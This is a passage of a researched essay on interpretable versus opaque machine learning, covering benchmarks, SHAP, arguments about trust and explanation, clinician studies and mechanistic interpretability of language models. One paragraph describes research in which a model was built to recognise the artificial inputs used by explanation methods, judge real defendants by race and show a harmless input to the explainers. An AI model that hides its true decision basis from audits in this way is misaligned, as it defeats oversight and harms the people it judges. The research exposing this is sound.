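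| Method | All 51 datasets | 38 classification | 13 regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear model (interpretable) | 33.8% | 32.1% | 38.7% |
| Explainable boosting machine (interpretable) | 20.6% | 22.1% | 16.4% |
| Random forest (opaque) | 22.7% | 25.0% | 15.9% |
| LightGBM (opaque) | 17.1% | 19.3% | 10.6% |
| LimiX-2 (opaque) | 3.3% | 4.1% | 1.0% |

The explainable boosting machine is a later version of the additive model from the pneumonia study. It beats the random forest overall and is not far behind LightGBM, which adds up many small decision trees. LimiX-2 is far ahead of all of them. It is a *tabular foundation model*, a network that developers train on a huge number of tables so that it can make predictions for a new table from its labelled rows without further training.

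By these averages, LimiX-2's error is roughly 18% lower than the explainable boosting machine's. Reducing error by 18% would raise an AUC of 0.85 to about 0.877, a larger gain than the gap between any two models in the pneumonia table. The explainable boosting machine's figure rose from 14.4% in the 2025 version of the leaderboard to 20.6%. Most of that rise probably comes from better competitors, since the measure compares each method with the best in the pool.

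So there is now an accuracy gap on ordinary tables, though not on all of them. The figures also apply only to new cases that resemble the old ones, because Erickson and colleagues chose datasets that they could fairly split at random and left distribution shift for later work. An error like the asthma pattern would raise a model's score on such a test.

Some researchers are trying to make the newer methods easier to inspect. In *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression*, Miftachov, Charron and Valentin (2026) replaced the last layer of a tabular foundation model so that each prediction is a weighted average of the known outcomes in the training data. The modified model did about as well as existing tabular foundation models on 55 datasets. A doctor using such a model could see which past patients influenced a prediction and by how much. But a large network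 still computes how similar two patients are, and *TabPFN Through The Looking Glass* (2026) describes researchers' understanding of such networks as very limited.

*XNNTab* (2025) presents an interpretable neural network that beat other interpretable models on nearly all of its test datasets and matched the opaque ones on two. These results are encouraging, but the network does not appear in the 99-entry leaderboard.

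The weaker claim, that interpretable models take more effort, has some support. In *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026) ran 16 interpretable methods on 216 datasets and found that those that search for an especially compact model take much longer to train, which they call an "interpretability tax". But not every interpretable method is slow to train, and some opaque methods are slow too. In Erickson and colleagues' tests, the explainable boosting machine took about three times as long to train and tune as LightGBM, but only a fifth as long as RealMLP, an opaque neural network. Interpretable models can also need more work from people who know the subject, as Rudin accepts.

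### Images and language

The gap is much larger for images and text. In 1998 Yann LeCun and colleagues tested programs on handwritten digits. A linear model, which gives each pixel a fixed weight, misread about 12% of them, while their best neural networks misread fewer than 1%.

The nearest thing to an interpretable language model is a table of word sequences like IBM's. Tomáš Mikolov and colleagues reported in 2011 that a table of sequences of up to five words had a perplexity of 141 on a standard collection of newspaper text. In 2020 OpenAI's GPT-3 scored about 20 on the same collection, a fall from 7.1 to 4.4 bits per word. Part of the difference is because GPT-3 had trained on far more text. But no interpretable model of any size can hold a conversation or translate a document as well as current language models do.

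A small example shows why additive models struggle with language. Suppose a program adds up a fixed number for each word in a film review and calls the review favourable if the total is above zero. To classify "good" as favourable and "not good" as unfavourable, it needs a negative number for "not". But to classify "bad" as unfavourable and "not bad" as favourable, it needs a positive number for "not", so no set of numbers gets all four phrases right.

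Adding a term for each pair of words solves this case. However, a vocabulary of 10,000 words has about 50 million pairs, and a phrase like "not at all what I would call good" would need terms for more than two words. Images are harder still, because the brightness of one pixel means almost nothing by itself, and thousands of pixels change if a cat moves slightly to the left.

Each column in a patient record already has a meaning, often because a person has done the difficult work of interpreting the raw data. The inputs to the pneumonia model included findings from chest X-rays, such as a collapsed lung. Someone had looked at the image and written down what it showed, so the additive model did not have to process pixels.

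Rudin includes computer vision among the fields where interpretable models could replace opaque ones. In 2019 Chaofan Chen, Rudin and colleagues built a network that identifies a bird by comparing parts of its photograph, such as the head or a wing, with similar parts of training photographs. It was nearly as accurate as an ordinary network of the same type. The user can see which examples the network matched, but an opaque network calculates the similarity, as in Miftachov and colleagues' tabular model.

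### How SHAP explains a prediction

Post hoc explanation methods are meant to let developers keep an accurate but opaque model and add explanations to it. One of the most popular is SHAP, which Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee introduced in 2017. It assigns each input a share of the prediction, using a formula from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its members.

Suppose a model predicts these (invented) risks of death, and that the four kinds of patient are equally common:

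| | No cancer | Cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Young | 4% | 20% |
| Old | 12% | 44% |

The average prediction is 20%. To explain the 44% for an old patient with cancer, SHAP reveals the inputs one at a time and records how the average prediction changes. Revealing that the patient is old raises it from 20% to 28%, and revealing the cancer then raises it to 44%. In the other order, cancer raises it from 20% to 32%, and age raises it to 44%. Age therefore adds 8 points in one order and 12 in the other, which averages to 10. Cancer adds 16 or 12, which averages to 14. The two contributions and the starting average add up to the prediction:

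20 + 10 + 14 = 44

With more inputs, SHAP averages over every possible order in which the inputs could become known. The pneumonia model has 46 inputs, which gives about 70 trillion combinations of known and unknown inputs, so programs usually estimate the result from a sample or use a shortcut for a particular type of model.

The answer also depends on the comparison group. If all the other patients are old, the average prediction is 28%, and revealing this patient's age doesn't change it. Age now gets 0 and cancer gets 16, even though the model and the patient are the same as before. The 0 doesn't mean the model ignores age, since it would still give a young patient with cancer 20% instead of 44%.

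### How explanations can mislead

Dylan Slack and colleagues showed in 2020 that a dishonest developer can exploit explanation methods such as SHAP and LIME, the latter of which fits a simple formula around a single case. Both methods feed the model artificial cases and record its output. Slack and colleagues built a program that could usually distinguish artificial cases from real ones. It classified real defendants by race alone, but used a harmless input for the artificial cases. LIME's explanations then pointed to the harmless input, and SHAP's often did too.

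Explanations can also fail without deliberate manipulation. In 2018 Julius Adebayo and colleagues tested methods that highlight the parts of an image that supposedly most influence a network's output. They replaced the network's trained weights with random numbers, so it could no longer recognise anything. Some methods passed the test, but others still produced almost the same highlights, apparently because they mostly traced the edges in the picture.

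A second experiment by Adebayo and colleagues, in 2022, is closer to the asthma problem. They trained image networks on pictures with a planted clue, such as a tag that went with one of the answers, and checked whether explanations revealed that the networks relied on it. The explanations often didn't help someone who didn't already suspect the clue. The researchers in the pneumonia project worried about this kind of unknown pattern.

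Satyapriya Krishna and colleagues found that when popular explanation methods disagree about which inputs matter most, users generally have no principled way to choose between them.

### Asking a definite question

Bordt and colleagues trace many of these failures to vague questions. They say that an explanation has an "interpretation" only if it captures some ordinary idea and the connection between the two is clear. "Which inputs are important?" doesn't meet this standard, because people can mean several things by "important". They compare such explanations with p-values, which have an exact meaning but which scientists often misread as the probability that a hypothesis is true. Misreadings are even more likely when a number has no clear meaning.

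They recommend starting from a specific question and choosing a method that answers it. For example, a SHAP value of zero for race doesn't show that a model treats racial groups equally. They doubt that any single number could settle a question as broad as whether to trust a model.

In 2024, Blair Bilodeau and colleagues reached a similar conclusion by proving that, for flexible models such as neural networks, SHAP and related methods can be no better than random guessing at showing how changing an input would affect a prediction. They point out that running the model repeatedly with different inputs can work better once the question is clearly defined.

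A definite question about the pneumonia networks would have been whether recording asthma lowers a patient's predicted risk. Anyone could have answered it by running the network twice for each patient, changing only the asthma entry. The researchers could have tested all 46 inputs this way, so opacity did not prevent them from finding the asthma pattern.

It would have been much harder to show that nothing else was wrong with the neural network. A neural network can respond to any combination of inputs, and 46 inputs form 1,035 pairs and 15,180 groups of three. The additive model cannot contain an effect of three inputs together, so its 56 graphs show everything it does.

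## What an explanation adds to a good track record

If the most accurate model for a task is opaque, a hospital that wants the extra accuracy has to do without an explanation. Some philosophers think the hospital loses very little, because thorough testing already shows whether the system works. Others point to things that test results don't provide, such as a reason that a rejected applicant can dispute.

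### The argument from medicine

The philosopher Alex John London made a well-known case for relying on results in 2019. Doctors have prescribed lithium to stabilise mood for half a century, although nobody is certain why it works. They also prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone could explain how it relieves pain. London's argument goes roughly like this:

1. Where people understand causes poorly, careful tests are better evidence that something works than a theory of why it should.
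2. Medicine is such a field, so doctors are right to use well-tested treatments that nobody can explain.
3. Researchers can test an opaque AI system as carefully as they test a treatment.
4. So a hospital shouldn't choose a less accurate system just because people can understand it.

London calls a blanket preference for simpler models a "lethal prejudice", because patients can die when a hospital chooses a less accurate test over a more accurate one.

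The history of medicine supports premise 1 well. Surgeons long removed as much tissue as possible from women with breast cancer, on the theory that this made the cancer less likely to return. Clinical trials eventually showed that the theory was false. In another trial, people at high risk of lung cancer took beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A, which many expected to protect them. They developed more cancer than the comparison group, and the organisers stopped the trial early.

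Premise 2 needs qualifying, because doctors who don't know how a drug helps may still know how it does harm. *Justifiability and AI* (Babic, Cohen and Savulescu, 2026) gives paracetamol as an example of a drug that people trust although nobody fully understands how it relieves pain. But pharmacologists know how an overdose damages the liver, and this knowledge led them to an antidote. So people have more reason to trust paracetamol than its track record alone.

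Babic and colleagues say that this trust comes mostly from institutions, such as regulators that require large trials. To show that understanding isn't enough for trust, they imagine a simple program that allocates donor organs fairly, except that it marks down anyone who drives a red sports car. Learning about this rule would indeed make people trust the program less. But the example also shows why it helps to be able to read the rules, since someone who checked only whether the organs generally went to suitable patients could easily miss the problem.

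### Testing a drug and testing a model

Researchers can test an AI system in a randomised trial without being able to explain how it works. They assign people by chance to care with or without the system, so that only chance makes the groups differ in other ways. In Sweden, Kristina Lång and colleagues ran such a trial of breast cancer screening with more than 100,000 women. For half of them, two radiologists read each mammogram as usual. For the other half, an AI system marked suspicious areas and selected the mammograms that needed two readers instead of one. Screening with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 without it, and took 44% fewer readings.

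A trial shows how well something works under particular conditions, and those conditions can change faster for a model than for a drug. Even if nobody alters a model's weights, its accuracy can change with the scanner, the way staff record information and the mix of patients. In April 2020 the University of Michigan's hospital switched off a program that warned of sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, because the covid pandemic had changed the hospital's mix of patients and the program was raising false alarms.

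A drug's track record is usually a better guide to its future performance than an AI system's, although drugs can also stop working, as antibiotics do when bacteria become resistant. Human bodies work in much the same way from one hospital to the next, but a hospital can replace all the scanners that produce an AI system's input in a week. Developers also change the models themselves. A company can replace the model behind a chatbot and keep the name, whereas a drug company can't replace a molecule and rely on the old trial.

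London's proposal allows for much of this. Hospitals would use a system only for the tasks on which researchers had tested it, compare it with standard care, and keep checking it afterwards. Under those conditions, the argument is strong for a program that reads mammograms but much weaker for a general chatbot, because people ask chatbots about more things than any set of trials could cover.

### Computational reliabilism

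Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, defend a more general version of the argument, called *computational reliabilism*. It holds that a doctor is justified in believing a system's result if the system is a reliable process, meaning one that gives trustworthy results most of the time. They list four kinds of evidence for reliability:

- checks of the system against known solutions and experimental data
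- tests of whether its results depend on questionable assumptions in the model
- its past successes and failures in use
- the judgement of experts

They also argue that post hoc explanations don't solve the problem of opacity. If a second program produces a heatmap of what influenced the first, the doctor needs a reason to believe the heatmap, and the second program may be just as hard to understand.

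This is a good objection to accepting heatmaps without checking them, but it doesn't apply to every explanation. Reading an interpretable model doesn't require a second program, and neither does rerunning an opaque model with one input changed. Durán and Jongsma themselves list transparency as a further sign of reliability, and even call it necessary, so the dispute is partly about how much transparency is enough.

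Whether a system is right "most of the time" also depends on which cases are counted. Durán and Jongsma note that IBM's cancer adviser, Watson for Oncology, was not equally reliable at a New York cancer centre and a Copenhagen hospital. A system can also be right for 95% of patients overall but for a much smaller share of those with a rare condition. Grote argues in *The Allure of Simplicity* that opacity matters in medicine to the extent that it makes it harder to ensure a model works on new patients, or harder for clinicians to make good decisions with it.

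People can agree that a result is reliable and still disagree about what to do. In Durán and Jongsma's example, a system warns that a premature baby is at higher risk of sepsis. One doctor gives antibiotics at once, while another waits for symptoms because antibiotics have side effects. Both believe the warning and both put safety first. In *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021) find some of this persuasive but think the gap between justified belief and justified action still gives reasons for fear. The doctors need to know how high the risk is and how harmful the drugs are, and they can know both without knowing how the system works. But if the system recommended antibiotics directly, they would also need to know how it had weighed the side effects.

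### The double-standard objection

*Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, a 2019 paper by John Zerilli and colleagues, objects that critics demand more openness from machines than people can offer. A loan officer can give reasons for refusing someone, but those may not be the real reasons. For example, a well-dressed applicant may have a better chance than a scruffy one, and few loan officers would admit that, even to themselves. Zerilli and colleagues do support a right to explanation, but they want the kind of explanation people give one another, which mentions a few main considerations and leaves out the inner workings.

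In *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, Hill sets out the double standard argument in two premises. The first is that opaque AI systems are at least as transparent as human decision-makers. The second is that, if so, it is a mistake to worry that AI systems should be more transparent.

Even if the first premise is true, the second doesn't follow, because people's decisions may not be transparent enough either. There are also good reasons to treat algorithms and people differently. *Algorithmic and human decision making*, by Günther and Kasirzadeh, defends a higher standard for algorithms in two kinds of situation. One reason is scale. A prejudiced loan officer affects only some of a bank's applicants, but if every bank buys the same model, a single fault can lead all of them to reject the same person.

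People also have a fair idea of how other people make mistakes. No one expects a radiologist to diagnose pneumonia by working out which hospital took the X-ray. In 2018 John Zech and colleagues found that networks trained to detect pneumonia could identify the hospital almost perfectly, and that they often did worse on X-rays from hospitals not represented in their training data.

Models are easier than people to test repeatedly. An auditor can submit the same loan application to a model a thousand times, changing only the name, but a loan officer would soon notice the repetition. So a bank can reasonably require more testing of a model than of its staff. It can also ask its staff questions that a model can't reliably answer.

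### Warning of failure, and repair

Maya Krishnan's *Against Interpretability* (2020) argues that people usually want interpretability as a means to some other goal, which they can often pursue directly. For example, a bank that wants to avoid discrimination can compare how its model treats different groups without explaining how the model works. This is good advice when people know what to measure, but it helps less with problems nobody has thought of, like the rule about red sports cars.

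People want explanations partly because they can reveal a problem before a system fails. Engineers who understood the physics of tides could estimate what a deeper channel would do before anyone dredged it. With a medical network, much less knowledge can be enough. Someone who learns that it relies on signs of which hospital took the X-ray has a reason not to use it elsewhere, even without understanding the rest of it. Testing it at a second hospital could reveal the same weakness without any explanation, but only if somebody thinks to run that test. Monitoring the network in use can catch changes that nobody foresaw, but by then some patients may already have been misdiagnosed.

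Explanations can also help developers repair a network. Tests can show that it misses tumours in one group of patients, and developers can often improve it by training it on more images from that group. A partial explanation, such as finding that a ruler in the image causes errors, can help them choose which images to collect. With a full account of the mechanism, they could also work out what else a repair would change.

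### Intellectual debt

The legal scholar Jonathan Zittrain says people take on *intellectual debt* when they use an answer without knowing why it is right. Doing so can be sensible. Refusing a life-saving drug because nobody can explain how it works would be foolish, and a recipe program that recommends peanut butter and banana on pizza needs no theory. Zittrain worries about the total debt, because machine learning spreads the use of unexplained answers from drug discovery to many other fields, and the systems will affect one another.

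His example comes from Amazon in 2011, where two sellers offered the same used biology book. Seller A set a price at 99.83% of seller B's, presumably to be the cheapest. Seller B charged 127.059% of A's price, perhaps because B didn't own a copy and would have to buy A's. After one round of changes, each price was about 1.268 times what it had been, since

0.9983 × 1.27059 ≈ 1.268

At that rate a $50 book passes $1.7 million after 44 rounds. A's price did reach $1.7 million, and kept rising.

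However, both pricing rules were simple enough for anyone to understand. The trouble came from their combination, and explaining either rule alone wouldn't have revealed it. An upper limit on prices would have contained the damage even without an explanation. The case is therefore good evidence that testing systems one at a time isn't enough, but weak evidence that opacity is to blame.

Drug interactions show what a theory adds. With 100 drugs, there are 4,950 pairs that might interact badly and far more combinations of three or more, so researchers can't run a trial on each. But if they know that the same liver enzyme breaks down two of the drugs, they have a reason to test that pair first, even if they don't know either drug's full mechanism. For AI systems, a record of which systems use which others' outputs would be a start, and Zittrain proposes keeping track of where people have used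 unexplained answers.

He also worries that companies will be satisfied with answers and research funding will shift accordingly, so fewer people will look for the theory. More testing can't solve that problem, because the problem is the lack of a theory.

### Grounds on which to object

Someone who loses a job or a loan may want an explanation for reasons unrelated to accuracy. *The Right to Explanation*, by the philosopher Kate Vredenburgh, bases a moral right on what she calls *informed self-advocacy*. This means being able to have a say in the rules, adjust one's behaviour to them and challenge mistakes. She argues that:

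1. People have a strong interest in self-advocacy when they are subject to powerful institutions that they can't reasonably avoid.
2. Opaque decisions threaten that interest.
3. Explanations are necessary to protect it.
4. Institutions can provide them at a tolerable cost.

Vredenburgh discusses Kyle Behm, who applied for a series of low-skilled jobs he was qualified for and got none of them. A friend told him he had scored "red", the lowest result, on a personality test. His father, a retired lawyer, recognised possible discrimination against people with a mental illness and filed a complaint. Vredenburgh argues that evidence alone isn't enough for most applicants, who don't have a lawyer in the family, and that they also need to know why the employer thinks the test is relevant.

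She doesn't think people are owed the full mechanism. An Australian government program shows why a general description can be enough. The program looked for welfare overpayments by spreading a person's yearly income evenly over the year. Suppose, for illustration, that someone earned 26,000 dollars in six months of seasonal work and nothing in the other six. The program would calculate an income of about 1,000 dollars every fortnight, so the government could demand repayment of benefits the person had correctly claimed while out of work. Anyone who knows the averaging rule can see this mistake.

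That program was simple, though, and premise 4 is harder to defend for an opaque model. Vredenburgh suggests explaining such a model through a simpler one that gives similar results. But Rudin's objection to substitute models applies here, and Vredenburgh accepts that false explanations are useless or harmful. An applicant who raises their income because of a false explanation, and is refused again, is worse off than one who got no explanation.

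Cordasco and Véliz (2026) argue that an explanation helps people stand up for themselves only if it is true and they can check it. They argue that meeting both conditions makes decisions less accurate when the decisions are open-ended, meaning that the decision-maker has to discover the criteria along the way. They conclude that helping people stand up for themselves can't by itself justify a general right to an explanation, although legality, fairness or trust may still require one in some cases. *No right to an explanation* goes further and denies that the right exists in most cases.

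Their objection is convincing for choosing a company's next head of research, where nobody can list in advance everything that matters. It is less convincing for deciding on a standard loan, because a bank can set its criteria beforehand and publish them.

Babic and colleagues propose replacing explanation with justification. They compare an algorithm to a trial judge. An appeals court checks the judge's decision for legal errors and sound reasons, but doesn't ask what actually led the judge to it. Similarly, a bank could defend its use of income in lending without explaining its model. Justification helps applicants when a policy is unfair, but not when there has been a clerical error. If someone left a zero off an applicant's income, the applicant needs to know what figure the bank used.

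### Someone to answer for the decision

Critics also worry that nobody can take responsibility for a decision that nobody understands. Durán and Jongsma reply that doctors already answer for their use of MRI scanners, though few could explain how the scanners work. The comparison is incomplete because engineers can explain how a scanner works, whereas developers often can't explain an opaque model's outputs. Still, they are right about one kind of responsibility, since a hospital can compensate a patient and state who chose the system, on what evidence and with what limits, without explaining the mechanism.

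Many organisations also rely on a person to catch the system's mistakes. That person needs a way to tell a wrong output from a right one, and explanations are supposed to help.

### Whether explanations help people catch errors

*Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, a 2026 review, found 13 studies that measured whether explanations improved clinicians' performance with AI. Five found an improvement, six found no effect and two found a decline.

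Explanations also tend to help less than the AI's advice does. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time on their own, 87.7% with the AI's prediction, and 88.5% when they also saw a highlighted image, though that last gain could easily be due to chance.

Two studies gave clinicians AI advice on diagnosing melanoma, a skin cancer, with and without explanations designed to resemble a dermatologist's. Both measured balanced accuracy, the average of the success rates on cancerous and harmless spots. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (2024) found that AI advice raised mean balanced accuracy from 66.2% to 72.3% among 109 clinicians, but explanations added no significant further gain among 116. *Dermatologist-like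 explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (2025) reported a statistically significant rise among 76 dermatologists, from 79.9% with advice alone to 82.7% with explanations, although 20 of them did worse with explanations.

Explanations can raise people's average accuracy without helping them catch more of the AI's errors. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), people accepted correct advice 74.6% of the time with explanations and 69.9% without. They corrected wrong advice 37.7% of the time with explanations and 40.0% without, a difference that could be chance. At these rates, if the AI were right in 80% of cases, explanations would raise the share of cases that people handled well from 63.9% to 67.2%. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) describes a similar pattern in an earlier experiment, where explanations helped when the AI was right and hurt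 when it was wrong.

Explanations can merely make advice more convincing. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) measured how often people switched to the AI's answer after first choosing a different one. People with no experience of AI who saw written explanations switched 76.7% of the time when the AI was right and 73.3% when it was wrong. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), 24 of the 80 people who saw only the AI's prediction were more accurate than the AI. The share was about the same with neutral explanations and lower with explanations written to persuade.

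Other experiments are more encouraging. In *Show me the evidence* (2026), explanations that pointed to specific evidence for or against a factual claim didn't make people rely on wrong advice any more or any less. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) appears to report the same experiment, and its statistics imply 208 participants. In *Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals’ comprehension*, a 2025 study of people without medical training reading radiology reports, some participants who had made a mistake corrected it after seeing the explanation for a wrong AI prediction, apparently because they could see that the reasoning was bad.

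*Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) offers a plausible reason for the differences. Explanations can improve a decision only if they provide useful information that the person doesn't already have. In its reanalysis of two earlier experiments, all three types of explanation helped people detect deceptive texts but added little when people judged whether a text was positive or negative, which most readers can already do.

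A hospital should test its doctors and the AI system together, including on cases where the system is wrong, rather than assume that adding explanations will make the doctors good at catching errors. Few researchers run such tests. *AI in Point-of-Care Imaging for Clinical Decision Support*, another 2026 review, found that 15 of 20 studies didn't mention explainability and that none measured whether explanations changed clinicians' decisions. But these experiments mostly concern people making one decision at a time, so they provide little evidence about whether an engineer with weeks to study a model could use explanations to find a fault that affects thousands of cases.

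### A film, a scan and a loan

How much an explanation adds depends on what the system is for. The table compares a film recommender, a program that looks for tumours in scans and a model that refuses a loan.

| What people need | Film recommendation | Tumour scan | Refused loan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning of failure | Records of whether people finish the films | Tests at each hospital and after each change of equipment | Repayment records, and some knowledge of what the model relies on |
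| Repair | Retraining | A partial explanation of what misled the program, then new tests | Correction of the applicant's data or the bank's criteria |
| Grounds to object | None, since the viewer can pick another film | A second reading or a biopsy | The criteria, the data used and what would change the result |
| Someone to answer | The company, for general complaints | A doctor who can overrule the program | A person at the bank who can reverse the decision |

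For film recommendations, a good track record is enough. A bad recommendation wastes an evening at most, and the viewer is the best judge of it. The label "Because you watched *Alien*" may be helpful, but it matters little whether it is true.

Testing provides most of the reason to trust a program that reads scans, because a biopsy or a later scan can often show whether the program was right. A patient generally gains more from a second opinion than from an explanation of the network's weights. If the program marks a suspicious area, the radiologist can examine it, but the mark won't help with a tumour that the program missed.

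The loan is the hardest of the three to judge by results. A bank learns whether people repay only if it lends to them, so it can't tell from its records how many of the people it refused would have repaid. It could find out by approving some of them at random, but that would cost money and few banks would want to do it. The applicant also has no test like a biopsy to check the decision against. They can point out that the bank has the wrong income or is using an unfair criterion, but only if they have a true account of how the bank decided. Loan applications are tables of data, where interpretable models tend to do fairly well, so a bank may be able to provide that account without losing much accuracy.

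## How much of a large language model can be explained

No interpretable model can do a chatbot's job nearly as well, so a true account of why a chatbot gave an answer has to come from the trained network itself. *Mechanistic interpretability* is research that tries to work out the mechanism inside such a network. Researchers usually describe part of the network's internal activity in terms people can follow and put the rest in an error term, much as a regression does with house prices.

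### Neurons and features

For each token (a word or piece of a word), a language model computes a list of numbers, often thousands long, called an *activation*. The list passes through many layers, each of which adds to it. Attention layers bring in information from other tokens. The remaining layers consist of *neurons*. Roughly speaking, a neuron computes a weighted sum of the numbers in the list and, if the sum is high enough, "fires", adding a fixed pattern of numbers to the list. The more strongly it fires, the more of the pattern it adds. The model uses the final list to calculate the probability of each possible next token.

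Early attempts to study networks by finding out what makes each neuron fire had discouraging results. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, recalls a famous neuron in an image network that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. In 2023, a project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI could interpret only about 1.7% of neurons, even by its most generous measure.

The leading explanation was *superposition*, the idea that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons. For example, a network with two neurons can represent three concepts as three directions on a flat sheet, 120 degrees apart. If only one concept is present at a time, later layers can identify it, even though neither neuron represents a single concept. On this view, researchers should look for these directions, which they call *features*, instead of neurons.

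### Sparse autoencoders

A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) is a second network that researchers train to find features. It rewrites an activation *x* as

*x = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + e*

Here *b* is a fixed list of numbers, each *d* is the direction of one feature, each *f* is the strength of that feature for this token, and *e* is the error. An SAE can have millions of features, but for any one token most of the strengths are zero, which is what "sparse" means.

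Nobody tells the SAE which features to look for. A computer adjusts it over a huge number of activations to make this total as small as possible:

*‖e‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + …)*

The first term is the squared size of the error. The second penalizes the use of features, and *λ* sets how heavy the penalty is. Afterwards, researchers read the passages where a feature is strongest and give the feature a label, such as "Texas".

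Suppose an activation has just three numbers, (2, 3.8, 3.4), and *b* is zero. The SAE has a "Texas" feature with direction (1, 0, 0) and a "capital city" feature with direction (0, 0.6, 0.8). With strengths of 2 and 5, they add up to (2, 3, 4), which leaves an error of (0, 0.8, −0.6). The squared sizes add up as they did for the house prices:

30 = 4 + 25 + 1

The error is 1/30 of the total, or about 3%. But the penalty lowers the strengths. With *λ* at 1, the SAE's loss is lowest when they are 1.5 and 4.5, which raises the error to 5%. Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues reduced such side effects in *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* by applying the penalty only to the choice of features, not to the estimate of their strengths.

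Researchers often report the share of *variance explained*:

*1 − (total of ‖e‖²) / (total of ‖x − average x‖²)*

Researchers also measure how much of the model's performance remains when they replace an activation *x* with the sparse autoencoder's (SAE's) reconstruction of it and let the model continue running. Suppose the model's cross-entropy is 3.0 bits per token normally, 3.2 with the replacement and 7.0 when they set the activation to zero (invented figures). The SAE then recovers (7.0 − 3.2)/(7.0 − 3.0), or 95%, of the loss. This score makes the SAE look better than it is, because a model with one of its activations set to zero can barely predict text. In 2024, Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI used a stricter comparison, with models trained using less computing power. When they replaced an activation in GPT-4 with the output of an SAE with 16 million features, GPT-4 predicted text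 about as well as a model trained with a tenth of its computing power.

### What the error contains

House prices may vary partly by chance, but the model calculates an activation from the text, and the same text gives the same activation. Everything in *e* is therefore either something the SAE missed or a mistake it introduced.

*Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) examines this error in Gemma 9B, a Google model. Larger SAEs make smaller errors, but the average squared error follows a curve of the form

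*error = c + a/nᵏ*

where *n* is the number of features and *c* is a constant above zero. If the curve continues, adding features will never bring the error below *c*.

The study splits the error into three parts: absent features, which a larger SAE would find; linear error, which a weighted sum of the activation's own numbers can predict; and nonlinear error, which is the rest. A large fraction of the error was linearly predictable, and large SAEs tended to do badly on the same tokens as small ones. The nonlinear part was harder to break down into further features, but it still worsened the model's predictions in proportion to its size. So part of what is missing may not consist of features of this kind.

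A sparse autoencoder's errors can also disturb a model's output more than random errors of the same size. Wes Gurnee found this in 2024 when he replaced activations in GPT-2 with an autoencoder's reconstructions of them.

### From Dallas to Austin

A list of active features does not show how the model gets from a question to an answer. In *Circuit Tracing* (2025), Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic developed a method for tracing the steps. They trained a *cross-layer transcoder*, a relative of the SAE that imitates what the neurons add to the activations, and substituted its features for the neurons to make what they call a *replacement model*. The one for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model, had 30 million features, about 235 of them active per token, and a reconstruction error of 21.7%.

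The replacement is far from exact. In a small test model with 18 layers, it chose the same next token as the original in 50% of cases, excluding tokens that the original predicted incorrectly or with at least 80% probability. To make the outputs match on a particular prompt, researchers therefore add the difference between the two models back as *error nodes*. Nobody can interpret these nodes, but the amount of influence that passes through them shows how incomplete the explanation is.

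An *attribution graph* is a diagram of which features strengthened or weakened which others as the model produced one output token. Even a short prompt can produce millions of connections, so a program removes the weak ones and researchers group similar features by hand.

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the text "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which it completed with "Austin". Their attribution graph of the model's computation contained both a memorised link between the two cities and a longer route through Texas. On the longer route, features for Dallas strengthened features for Texas, while features for the word "capital" strengthened features that promote naming a capital. The Texas and capital-naming features together strengthened the features that promote "Austin".

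Because the graph describes the replacement model, Lindsey and colleagues tested it by changing features in the original:

- When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened but the group for naming a capital hardly changed. The model named other state capitals.
- When they suppressed the "capital" features, the Texas features hardly changed but the group for naming a capital weakened.
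- When they suppressed the group for naming a capital, the model continued with something other than a capital.
- When they replaced the Texas features with California features, which they had found by running the same prompt with Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento".

The last result is the most convincing. If the model had only memorised a link from Dallas to Austin, replacing Texas with California would not produce Sacramento. Swaps with places that aren't US states sometimes required a stronger intervention, perhaps because those features fit the mechanism less well.

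The method holds part of the network fixed during an intervention, so some effects on features are bound to match the graph. Lindsey and colleagues therefore give most weight to changes in the model's output. They also suppressed features by forcing them to negative values, which don't occur in normal use. The tests are good evidence that these features can control the answer, but weaker evidence of how much each route normally contributes.

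### How much the graphs cover

By their own rough estimate, Lindsey and colleagues got "satisfying insight" from about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The examples they published are successes, and even those explain only a small fraction of what the model does on each prompt. The researchers also took as given which earlier tokens the model draws on at each point, so their graphs can show that information moved from "Dallas" to the end of the sentence, but not why the model moved it.

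The evidence is stronger for single steps in the graph than for long chains. Ameisen and colleagues compared one feature's influence on another in the graph with the effect of removing the first feature from the original model, and found a rank correlation of 0.72, where 1 would be perfect agreement. When they made the same changes in both models, the results were reasonably similar one layer later, but the differences grew considerably over further layers.

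Lindsey and colleagues partly traced how a language model answered a medical question. They described a woman who was 30 weeks pregnant, with high blood pressure, a headache and pain under the right ribs, and asked the model which other symptom to check for. It suggested visual disturbances. Features for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous condition of pregnancy, were active although the word was not in the prompt. When the researchers suppressed these features, the model instead suggested decreased appetite, a symptom of the gallbladder problems that were the main alternative diagnosis.

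In another case, the model suggested asking a man with swollen ankles and shortness of breath about chest pain. The question was sensible, but the researchers could not tell from the graph whether the model had weighed the two likely diagnoses against each other. They warn that such examples do not justify trusting a model's medical answers without an expert.

### Disappointing results in practical tasks

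A *linear probe* is simpler than an SAE and often better at detecting a specific property. It multiplies each number in an activation by a weight and adds up the results. Researchers set the weights using labelled examples, such as harmful and harmless requests.

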